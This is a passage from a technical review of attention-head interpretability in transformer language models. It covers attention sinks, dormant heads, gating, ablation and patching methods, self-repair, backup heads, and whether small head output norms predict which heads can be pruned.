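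Fu and colleagues note that punctuation can attract a lot of attention, as sinks with short value vectors do, but often carries information gathered from the preceding words. They suggest identifying sinks by high attention and a low value norm together.

### Dormant heads depend on the input

A head that attends mostly to a sink token on one text may be active on another. Guo and colleagues first studied this in a one-layer model with a single attention head, trained on artificial sequences. After most tokens, the next token depended only on the current one, so the MLP could predict it without attention. Three trigger tokens were exceptions: the correct next token was the one just before the trigger, and copying it required attention.

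The trained head attended to that earlier token when the current token was a trigger, and to the start-of-sequence token otherwise. The researchers call the head active in the first case and dormant in the second. Removing the attention layer made the copying predictions worse than random guessing but did not affect the others.

They then looked for the same behaviour in Llama 2 7B and found a clear example in head 25 of layer 16, counting from zero. This head attended mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text, but to other tokens on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions noticeably worse on code but had little effect on Wikipedia text.

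The researchers chose this head because the condition that activates it is easy to describe. They report that many other heads also switch between the two states, often for less obvious reasons. They identified the dormant state from attention patterns and didn't report the norm of the head's output on either kind of text, so the claim that it writes a short vector on Wikipedia is a well-supported inference.

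Whether such a head counts as a small-norm head depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose a head's norm is 1 on code and 0.05 on prose, and 5% of the sample is code. Its average norm is about 0.10, and its root mean square norm is about 0.23. On a sample of Wikipedia alone, both would be 0.05, and a researcher would not see that the head writes larger vectors on code.

### How sinks form during training

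Guo and colleagues explain attention sinks as the result of a feedback loop. Suppose the model already predicts the next token well without a certain head, and adding an ordinary value vector would make the prediction worse. Training then moves the head's attention towards whichever token does the least harm. As that token's weight grows, anything unhelpful in its value vector does more damage, so training shrinks the vector. Attending to the token then does even less harm. The first token is a natural candidate because every later token can attend to it.

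In a simplified version of their one-layer model, they proved that if the sink's value vector is small and uniform, its attention score grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time. They also replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force the attention weights to add up to one. The model then learned to predict accurately on the artificial task without developing a sink or a shrunken value vector.

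Checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a predecessor of OLMo-2, show a similar pattern. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rose to between 90% and 100% early in training. The sink tokens' value norms then fell far below those of other tokens. Both changes were in the predicted directions, but that doesn't prove that each drives the other, and the measurements cover only one layer and one short prompt.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested what makes sinks common by training a series of 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models, changing one setting at a time. The sink ratio, a measure of how widespread sinks are among heads, rose from 4.1% when each head worked with 8 numbers per token to 46.0% with 128. They attribute this to larger heads having more room to keep the sink's key vector, which other tokens' queries match against, separate from the keys of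 ordinary tokens. Doubling the amount of training text raised the ratio further, to 63.3%.

The same experiments show that a model can have sinks without massive activations, which are a few very large numbers in the residual stream of certain tokens, often the first. Researchers had often found the two together, but one change to the normalisation reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 and left the sink ratio at 42.0%.

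Attention sinks also form differently in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to an interaction between a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's effect on position information, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models have sinks but lack at least one of these components, so GPT-2's mechanism can't be universal.

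### Does gated attention remove sinks?

If heads use sinks because they can't attend to nothing, giving them another way to write a short vector should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu and colleagues tested this by multiplying each head's pre-projection output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. They trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model.

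| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each number in a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| Gates shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| Learned gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the current token, and it could close almost completely. This fits the idea that sinks let individual heads switch off at particular tokens. Sun and colleagues similarly found that gates removed sinks in their own models when they depended on the current hidden state and each head or channel had its own. Gates based only on position or the token's initial embedding left strong sinks in place. *Attention Sinks as Spectral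 Spikes* (2026) also reports that gating substantially weakens the concentration on the first token that otherwise develops during training.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the original gating results cover contexts only up to 128,000 tokens and models only up to 15 billion parameters, short of what companies now deploy. Gates also can't fix an existing model without retraining it, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

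Removing the sink doesn't make the heads equally active. Fu and colleagues show why by separating the sink from the rest of a head's output:

z_h = α_s v_s + (1 − α_s) z̃_h

Here α_s is the attention on the sink, v_s is its value vector, and z̃_h is the average that the head would have formed from the other tokens alone. If v_s is close to zero, the head's output is approximately z̃_h multiplied by 1 − α_s. A head that puts 95% of its attention on the sink therefore scales z̃_h by about 0.05, as a gate set to 0.05 would. An explicit gate can do this scaling without involving the first token.

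OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a third method. They add a learned number to the softmax calculation, and this number absorbs attention but has no value vector. DeepSeek-V4 does the same, but Fu and colleagues note that the first token can still receive substantial attention.

Researchers averaged the gate values, explicit or implied, for every head in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and the gated model Qwen3-Next. In all three, some heads had consistently high values and many had very low ones. In smaller models that the researchers trained, this inequality grew during training with all three designs and appeared earliest with explicit gates. So gating changes how a head switches off, but many heads are still nearly off most of the time.

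These figures describe gates, not head norms, so a head with an average gate of 0.2 can still write a long vector if its value vectors are long or its output block has a large gain.

The inequality doesn't seem necessary. When Fu and colleagues penalized uneven average gate values within a layer during training, the heads' activity became more even. Average benchmark scores rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.40 percentage points. The gains are small, but they suggest that training tends to leave some heads underused when a more even arrangement would work at least as well.

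### The constant part of a head's output

A large norm doesn't necessarily mean that a head is passing on much information. Its contribution at token t can be split into its average over many texts, m_h, and whatever is left:

c_h(t) = m_h + d_h(t)

The average of d_h is zero by definition, so the cross terms vanish and the squared norms add up:

average of ‖c_h‖² = ‖m_h‖² + average of ‖d_h‖²

Suppose one head's output has a constant part of length 5 and a varying part with a root mean square length of 1. Its root mean square norm is √26, or about 5.1, and 96% of its squared norm is constant. Another head has no constant part and a varying part with a root mean square length of 2. The first head's norm is about two and a half times the second's, but its output changes half as much from one input to another.

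Value biases, described earlier, are one source of a constant part in a head's output, and sinks may be another. Sun and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations have almost identical vectors after normalisation, whatever the original words were. In the seven models they checked, at least 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first in a text. They observed this in most layers, but not the earliest or last. Since a head multiplies the token's vector by fixed matrices, nearly identical inputs give nearly identical value vectors.

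A dormant head's remaining output could therefore point in a nearly constant direction. In the last row of the earlier table, the sink supplies 99% of the output's squared length, even though its value vector is only a tenth as long as the others. The length of the sink's contribution still varies with the amount of attention on the sink, so it could carry information to later layers about how active the head is, but little else.

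A third possible source is a component shared by many value vectors. For the head that averages 100 tokens with a shared component of 0.3, that component makes up 91% of the output's squared length. If the component is the same in every text, it belongs to the constant part, but if it reflects something specific to the text, such as its topic or language, it is information about the input, and averaging is a good way to extract it.

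None of the studies of head norms discussed so far reports the constant and varying parts of each head's output separately, so it is unclear how many of the largest heads in a typical layer are large mainly because of a fixed offset.

### When heads share value vectors

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. In the ungated baseline that Qiu and colleagues trained, 32 heads share four sets of keys and values, eight heads to a set. Each head still has its own queries and its own block of the output matrix.

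The heads in a group therefore average the same value vectors, and no head's pre-projection output can be longer than the longest of them. They also share a sink and its short value vector. If training shrinks the first token's value vector so that one head can attend to it and output little, the other heads in the group can no longer get much from that token either.

This gives the heads in a group the same upper limit, but their norms can still differ because their queries differ. One head can attend to an ordinary token while another attends to the sink. With the lengths used earlier, their pre-projection outputs would have lengths of 1 and about 0.1, respectively. Their output blocks can then widen or close this gap.

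Liu and colleagues encountered such mixed groups when building their system for skipping idle heads. The heads in a group share stored keys and values, so the system must skip the whole group or none of it. They note that a group can contain heads that rely on the first token to very different degrees, which makes it harder to separate idle groups from active ones. No one seems to have published a measurement of how strongly head norms within a group correlate.

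Rescaling a group's shared value matrix changes the pre-projection norm ‖z_h‖ of every head in the group by the same factor. Differences in ‖z_h‖ within a group therefore come only from where the heads attend, but differences between groups can also come from the scale of their value matrices. All the heads in a group could have small norms because their value matrix is small, even if large output blocks compensate for it.

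## How is a head's causal importance tested, and what distorts the result?

Researchers test a head's causal importance by ablation, which means replacing the head's output with something else and measuring how the model's predictions change. They often track logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The result depends on the replacement, how later layers respond to it, and the metric. Any of these can make an unimportant head look critical or a critical head look unimportant.

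### Zero, mean and resample ablation

In zero ablation, the researcher sets the head's output to zero while the model runs on a text, lets the later layers run as usual, and compares the predictions with those of the unmodified model.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other text, usually chosen at random. Both test whether the model needs the information that the head passes on about the current text. A resampled output is one the head actually produced, while an average may not resemble any of the head's outputs.

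The previous section split a head's contribution into a constant part m_h and a varying part d_h. Zero ablation removes both, mean ablation removes only d_h, and resample ablation swaps d_h for the varying part from another text. If D is the average squared length of d_h, the layer's output moves by these average squared distances:

- zero ablation: ‖m_h‖² + D
- mean ablation: D
- resample ablation: 2D

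This assumes that the reference texts resemble the test texts and that resampling picks an unrelated text. For the two heads compared in the previous section, the root mean square distances are:

| Head | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant part 5, varying part 1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Constant part 0, varying part 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Zero ablation therefore disturbs the layer more for the first head, and mean ablation disturbs it more for the second. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) points out that later components may rely on a head's average output like a bias term. Zeroing the head then removes an offset that a fixed vector could have supplied, so the damage overstates how much the model needs the head to process its input. Mean ablation leaves the offset in place.

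Zeroing can even push a signal past its opposite. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false one. If a component's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on its partner, replacing it with the value v amounts to a dose

λ = (a + a′ − 2v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to 5 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −5 on the true statement, far beyond the value for a false one, and +5 on the false statement, which exaggerates the signal that it is false. Mean ablation isn't neutral for every pair either, because a dataset's average only approximates each pair's midpoint. When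 the two activations are close together, even a small gap between the average and the midpoint produces a large dose.

Mean and resample ablation preserve information that is constant across the reference texts, so what they remove depends on which texts are chosen. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". They averaged each head's output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, because all of them repeat a name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes preserving shared information as useful because it lets researchers isolate one task while leaving general grammar processing intact.

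Resampling causes a different problem for heads that are small only on some texts. The head in the earlier example has a norm of 0.05 on prose and 1 on code. Replacing its output on prose with its output on code inserts a vector 20 times as long as the original. Any damage may come from the new vector, so it doesn't show that the model needed the original. Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem if the reference texts include code. Zero ablation would move the layer's output by only 0.05.

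### Patching between prompts and along paths

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher runs the model on both, stores a head's output from one run, inserts it into the other and checks whether the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. The first inserts an output from the corrupted prompt, which lacks the crucial information, into the run on the clean prompt to see whether this breaks the behaviour. The second inserts an output from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether this restores it. The two can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one of them breaks nothing, but restoring one of them brings the answer back.

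A patched head can affect every later component that reads from the residual stream. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) contrasts this with patching a single edge, which changes the head's output only where one chosen component receives it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to longer routes. To test whether head A influences the answer through head B, for example, a researcher would:

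1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the altered one, and store the outputs of the heads.
2. Rerun the original prompt with A's output from the altered one, hold the other heads at their original outputs, and record what B receives.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give B that recorded input, let everything after B respond normally, and measure the change in the answer.

According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalised the method to any number of paths. The 2023 paper presents the method as a formal way to state and test claims about where in a model a behaviour is located.

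These methods separate a head's total effect from its direct effect. The total effect, which ordinary ablation measures, is the change in the logits when the rest of the model can respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output, so the logits change only through the head's own vector in the residual stream. The indirect effect passes through later components. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from a head to the logits, they let MLPs respond, so their measure was slightly broader than the direct effect.

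### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that, for most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, removing the layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since later components lose an input too. The study used 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top prediction.

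In examples from "The Hydra Effect", ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which is the effect the title refers to. Late MLPs, which tended to lower the top token's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less when an attention layer had stopped promoting that token. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

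Wang and colleagues saw heads compensate for one another in GPT-2 small and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Compensation was later found in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using resample ablation. They define

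self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, and the model did better without the head.

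Some of this comes from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges whatever remains. For a head whose output reaches nothing but that final step, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after ablation. Take a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. On the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, normalisation offset about 30% of that effect on average, a figure they present as a rough indication.

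The formula suggests that this distortion is greater for large heads. Removing a head whose norm is 1% of the stream's can shrink the stream by at most 1%, so with a logit of 15 the first term can't be much more than 0.15. For a head at 10%, the term could reach about 1.7. An ablation study that compares large heads with small ones may therefore understate the importance of the large ones.

Zero ablation can change the residual stream's norm more than mean ablation or resampling does. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, zero ablation lowered the normalisation factor on every token Rushing and Nanda examined, compared with 98.75% of tokens for mean ablation and 90.66% for resampling. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Zero ablation can therefore understate or overstate a head's importance.

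Other repair comes from later components that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons of this kind often accounted for much of the repair. Some attention heads also cause repair in this way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task to two heads that suppress the predicted name.

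In that example the neuron's rule never changes. It subtracts 0.7 of whatever the head adds, before and after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works like this. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly over half of the model's total effect on the verdict. They then weakened or reversed that signal by set doses and fitted a line to the response of 81 downstream units, such as neurons and parts of heads:

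E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the unit's contribution to the verdict, and γ is a fixed coupling to the signal. Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, whereas a component that switched on only after damage would give a flat line with a bend in it. Of those 68 slopes, 52 were negative, so those units opposed the signal more when it was stronger. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). The size of γ also correlated with a measure of how the units connect, computed from the weights alone.

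This is good evidence against a special emergency response in those models, but it covers only one task and one token position. The researchers also chose units whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsity, so other units may behave differently. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in the larger models. Rushing and Nanda's figure was 30%, but it has a different denominator.

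### Backup heads and joint ablation

In the Mary-and-John task, three heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They used the term "backup name movers" for the eight of these heads with the largest direct influence after the removal. Rushing and Nanda note that the backups also copy names in more general text, so their role isn't limited to replacing removed heads.

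Removing heads one at a time can miss this kind of redundancy completely. If either of two heads can supply the answer, removing one costs nothing and removing both costs everything. When heads work in sequence, the error goes the other way: removing either one destroys the behaviour, so the two single effects add up to twice the joint effect. With δ for the damage from an ablation, the difference is the interaction

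I = δ_AB − δ_A − δ_B

which is positive for redundant heads and negative for heads in sequence. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, observe that one influential framework for testing explanations assumes that such interactions are absent, and that neural networks frequently violate the assumption.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the name-copying heads interact. Removing the three main heads reduced the logit gap of 2.57 by 0.28, or 11%, somewhat more than Wang and colleagues had found. Removing those three together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

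They also prove that a backup head and an irrelevant head can be indistinguishable in the intact model. Both can have the same output, the same gradient and no ablation effect, yet only the backup matters once the main heads are removed. Measuring head norms wouldn't separate them either, because identical outputs have identical norms.

Their method scores each head by how much its ablation effect grows after the main heads are removed. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were scored by ordinary single-head ablation. Removing other sets of three heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, no better than chance. The scores therefore depend on which heads are removed, but researchers must identify the main heads before using the method.

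There are too many combinations of heads to test them all, but a good search can find failures that simpler tests miss. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads, then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two behaved similarly when the removed heads were a random set or a whole category, but a step-by-step search for the worst case found sets that produced a gap between them of up to 87% of the full model's original score.

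### An audit of single-head ablation in GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested the most basic version of the procedure, zeroing one head at a time, on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In the main task, copying, the prompt listed four random words and repeated the first three, and the model had to predict the fourth. The comparison task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20. Each task had 200 examples, and Huang used half of the copying examples to pick heads and the other half to test them.

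The first problem was in the code of an existing program that Huang audited. To remove a head from GPT-2 small, a program should zero that head's 64 numbers in the list of 768 that the layer multiplies by the output matrix. This program instead used a hook, code that intercepts a vector while the model runs, to zero 64 of the 768 numbers after the multiplication, when each number can include something from all 12 heads. The hook therefore removed 64 coordinates of the whole layer's output and left the other 704 coordinates of the intended head's contribution untouched.

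The wrong and corrected methods gave almost unrelated results. Across the 144 heads, their measured effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

Accuracy was also a poor measure of the damage from an ablation. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of the additions right, so no ablation could make it worse. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, and there an ablation could make the correct answer much less probable without changing the model's top answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −0.83 nats (natural-log units) on copying and −7.44 nats on addition. A log-probability of −0.83 nats corresponds to a probability of about 44%.

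Huang picked the five heads whose removal hurt copying most. Three were in the first layer (heads 0, 7 and 10, counting from zero), one in the second (head 3) and one in the last (head 0). On the held-out examples, removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which would reduce a 44% probability to about 29%. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

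For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers as the chosen five.

| Heads | Average damage to copying (nats) | Middle 90% of the sets |
|---|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No set of either kind matched the chosen five, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws. The layer comparison is important because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where an ablation can disrupt all the layers that follow.

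The evidence that these heads matter specifically for copying is much weaker. Removing them hurt copying by only 0.139 nats more than addition, which implies that addition lost about 0.27 nats, or two thirds as much as copying. Compared with random heads, this difference had a p-value of 0.078. It shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274) in the one larger run, with 500 examples per task, that Huang had committed to in advance. In DistilGPT2, removing the chosen heads did hurt copying clearly more than addition (0.492 nats, p = 0.001). Addition is also an awkward comparison task for a model that can't add, because a change in the probability of an answer it never gets right may have little to do with arithmetic.

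The audit gives convincing evidence that removing these five heads does repeatable damage, but it doesn't establish why. Huang measured the head effects only with zero ablation, so a large constant output could explain some of the damage. The controls match the chosen heads by layer but not by norm, and the audit doesn't report norms. Huang also removed heads only one at a time, so the audit could have missed backup heads.

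### What a fair test of small-norm heads needs

Researchers should measure a head's norm and its effect on the same inputs and at the same token positions. The Llama 2 7B head mentioned earlier is active on code but mostly dormant on Wikipedia. Measuring its norm on Wikipedia and its effect on code would make it look both small and critical, even if it is never both at once.

The comparison heads should match the candidate in norm as well as layer. If ablating a small head does far more damage than ablating equally small heads in the same layer, the difference must come from what the head writes or which components read it. There may be few matching heads, though. If only three others in a 12-head layer have similar norms, the candidate can at best rank first of four, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Researchers could pool heads from neighbouring layers, using layer-relative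 norms, or test several small heads together.

Held-out data matter more as the number of heads grows. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. If none of them mattered and the measured effects were pure noise, the largest effect would still be expected to be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Choosing heads on one set of texts and testing them on another removes this selection bias.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, notes that researchers often don't state their replacement value, metric or reference distribution, although each can change the result. For a head with a small output norm, zero ablation tests whether the model needs the output at all, and mean ablation tests whether it needs the part that varies. Resampling adds a check with realistic outputs, as long as researchers also report how far each replacement moved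 the layer's output. The metric should be continuous, such as a log-probability or a logit difference, because ablating one small head may rarely change the model's top answer.

A small head that has no measurable effect in any of these tests could still be a backup. Ruling that out requires ablating it again after removing the heads it might replace.

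## Does a head's output size predict whether the model needs it?

Experiments suggest that a small output is a fairly good sign that a model can do without a head on the current input, but a much weaker reason to delete the head permanently. The most direct test would be to ablate every head in a large language model, one at a time, and compare the damage with the norm of the head's output, but researchers have mostly run other experiments. Some zeroed all the heads with small outputs together, some removed the heads that contribute most, and some measured causal importance without measuring output size.

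### Zeroing the smallest heads on each input

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and tried 12 scores for spotting inactive heads. Six of the scores describe a head by itself:

- its average attention to the first token
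- how concentrated its attention is
- the norm of the first token's value vector
- the average norm of all its value vectors
- the norm of its pre-projection output at the last token
- the norm of its pre-projection output, averaged over all tokens

The other six divide each of these by the average for the head's layer.

For each score, the researchers chose seven cutoffs that they expected to select between 0% and 30% of a model's heads, then ran MMLU with each cutoff. On every pass through the model, the program scored all the heads and set the output of each selected head to zero at every token position, so the selected heads could differ from one question to the next. They recorded the largest percentage of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, and repeated the test on PIQA and WinoGrande.

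| Benchmark | Chosen by attention to first token | Best of the other 11 scores | Range of the best across models | Models where layer-relative output norm did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% | 5.76–20.60% | 8 of 14 |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% | 11.45–28.66% | 5 of 14 |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% | 8.03–20.91% | 7 of 14 |

The first two percentage columns are averages over the 14 models. When the researchers ranked the scores by MMLU accuracy over the whole range of cutoffs, layer-relative output norm was in the top three for 13 of the 14 models.

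Scoring heads by their attention to the first token worked worst in the OLMo-2 family. In the base model, this score identified only 0.42% of heads as removable, compared with 8.34% for the layer-relative norm. One likely reason is that OLMo-2 uses two sink tokens, so the score misses heads that attend to the other one. It also misses heads whose outputs are small because they average many unrelated tokens.

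But the 12.18% figure uses whichever of 11 scores did best on the benchmark for each model, not output norm alone, and compares it with a single fixed score. Picking the best score after seeing the results favours the group of 11. The three models also tested after the output matrix allow a fairer comparison. In those models, attention to the first token identified only 2.64% of heads as removable on average, against the 8.60% given earlier for the layer-relative pre-projection norm. Output norm still identifies clearly more removable heads, but the share is smaller than 12.18%.

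How unequal the norms are also doesn't predict how many heads can be removed. Fine-tuning left the distribution of norms almost unchanged, as described earlier, yet the share of heads that could be removed on MMLU rose from 8.34% in the base OLMo-2 model to 18.95% after supervised fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 17.11% in the base model to 10.97% in the instruction-tuned one. Some of this may be noise from the 1% limit. On PIQA, when heads were chosen by their attention to the first token, 0.00% could be removed from Llama 3.1 8B and 31.30% from its instruction-tuned version, presumably because a small dip in accuracy at a low cutoff is enough to fail the test.

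In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the smallest 15% of heads have pre-projection norms below about 0.46 times their layer's mean. The base model has a similar distribution, but removing much more than 8% of its heads lowered its accuracy by over 1%. So some heads with less than half their layer's average norm probably contribute to the base model's answers, at least when it loses several of them at once.

### What an average over questions can miss

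MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, with four answer options each. Suppose one subject makes up 1% of the questions, and removing small heads lowers accuracy on that subject from 65% to 25%, the level of random guessing. The overall score would fall by 0.4 percentage points. Removing a head that the model needs only for one rare subject could therefore have little effect on the overall score.

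The benchmarks also require the model only to assign probabilities to a few fixed answers to each question, so it never has to build on its own text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that generating text is harder to test, because wrongly zeroing one head can spoil everything the model writes afterwards.

Choosing which heads to zero on each input also disrupts the model much less than deleting heads permanently. The Llama 2 7B head that is active on code and mostly dormant on Wikipedia would probably be zeroed on Wikipedia and kept on code, where the model needs it. If the procedure zeroes 12% of heads on each question, the share of heads zeroed on every question could be anywhere from 0% to 12%.

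The researchers saw some of this dependence on context when they gave OLMo-2-7B-Instruct three texts of increasing length. The percentage of heads with small layer-relative norms fluctuated while the texts were short and settled as the texts grew longer. The researchers also note that their best score saves no computation, since the program has to compute a head's output before it can measure the norm.

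### Deleting heads permanently

Two papers from 2019 are the usual starting point for work on removing heads, but neither chose heads by output size. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, by Voita and colleagues, trained a random on-off gate for each head, with a penalty for open gates. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, by Michel, Levy and Neubig, estimated how much the model's loss (its prediction error) would change if a head's output were scaled up or down. Both found that models could lose heads with little damage. As Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Head Gating*, later studies of head removal also focused on small custom-trained models and relatives of BERT, so there is less evidence about modern language models.

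Michel and colleagues' estimate helps to explain when norm should be a good guide. Multiply a head's contribution c_h by a gate g_h, which is normally 1. At a single token, the loss L then changes with the gate at the rate

∂L/∂g_h = ⟨c_h, ∇L⟩ = ‖c_h‖ · ‖∇L‖ · cos θ_h

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's attention output, and θ_h is the angle between that gradient and the head's contribution. All the heads in a layer add to the same output, so they share the same ∇L. For small changes, two heads in one layer with equal norms can therefore differ in importance only because their contributions point in different directions. ‖∇L‖ can also differ between layers.

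Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, tested several ways of removing heads permanently. Two of these use information close to head norm. One is Wanda, which multiplies each weight by the size of the activations that pass through it. If w_j is row j of a head's output block and z_j is the matching number in its pre-projection output, then

c_h = Σ_j z_j w_j, so ‖c_h‖ ≤ Σ_j |z_j| · ‖w_j‖

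Wanda's score, applied to the output block, sums products of this kind, so it roughly measures the head's size but ignores cancellation between the terms.

The other method, FLAP, multiplies the variance of each z_j by ‖w_j‖². This approximates the squared length of the part of a head's output that varies between inputs. According to Li and colleagues, FLAP also adds a constant bias to make up for what it removes. It therefore resembles mean ablation, whereas Wanda resembles zero ablation. FLAP already removes whole heads, and Liu and Liu adapted Wanda to do the same. They didn't measure head norms, so their results are only indirect evidence about output size.

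They removed a quarter of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and a seventh of those in Gemma 2 9B. TriviaQA questions have short factual answers, and GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems that the model has to work through in writing.

| Model | Method | PIQA | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 80.09% | 65.30% | 70.59% | 49.66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wanda | 76.93% | 39.45% | 45.05% | 0.76% |
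| Llama 3.1 8B | FLAP | 77.97% | 32.01% | 56.44% | 0.83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 81.34% | 70.64% | 71.48% | 68.31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Wanda | 81.39% | 70.60% | 60.29% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | FLAP | 78.56% | 67.82% | 9.95% | 0.00% |

Removing heads from Gemma with Wanda had no apparent effect on its PIQA and MMLU scores, but left the model unable to solve a single GSM8K problem. This makes it hard to treat an unchanged multiple-choice score as proof that heads are inactive.

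Liu and Liu attribute much of the difference between TriviaQA and GSM8K to length. A TriviaQA answer takes about 16 tokens and a GSM8K solution up to 256. If each token had an independent 1% chance of derailing the answer, the model would complete 16 tokens without derailing 85% of the time, but 256 tokens only 8% of the time. Slight damage can therefore cause a large failure on long answers, although Gemma's score of 0.00% suggests that its damage was more severe.

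Taking activations into account didn't consistently help, either. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing heads by the size of their weights alone left MMLU accuracy at 58.20%, well above the accuracy with Wanda or FLAP. In Qwen2-7B, with a seventh of the heads removed, Wanda did slightly better than weight size on MMLU (62.23% against 59.24%).

#### Depth can matter more than size

Liu and Liu also found that a head's layer strongly affects how much the model needs it. They removed the queries and keys from eight of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, so each token in those layers could use only its own value vector. MMLU accuracy fell from 65.30% to 58.73% when they changed the top eight layers, and to 22.95%, slightly worse than guessing, when they changed the bottom eight.

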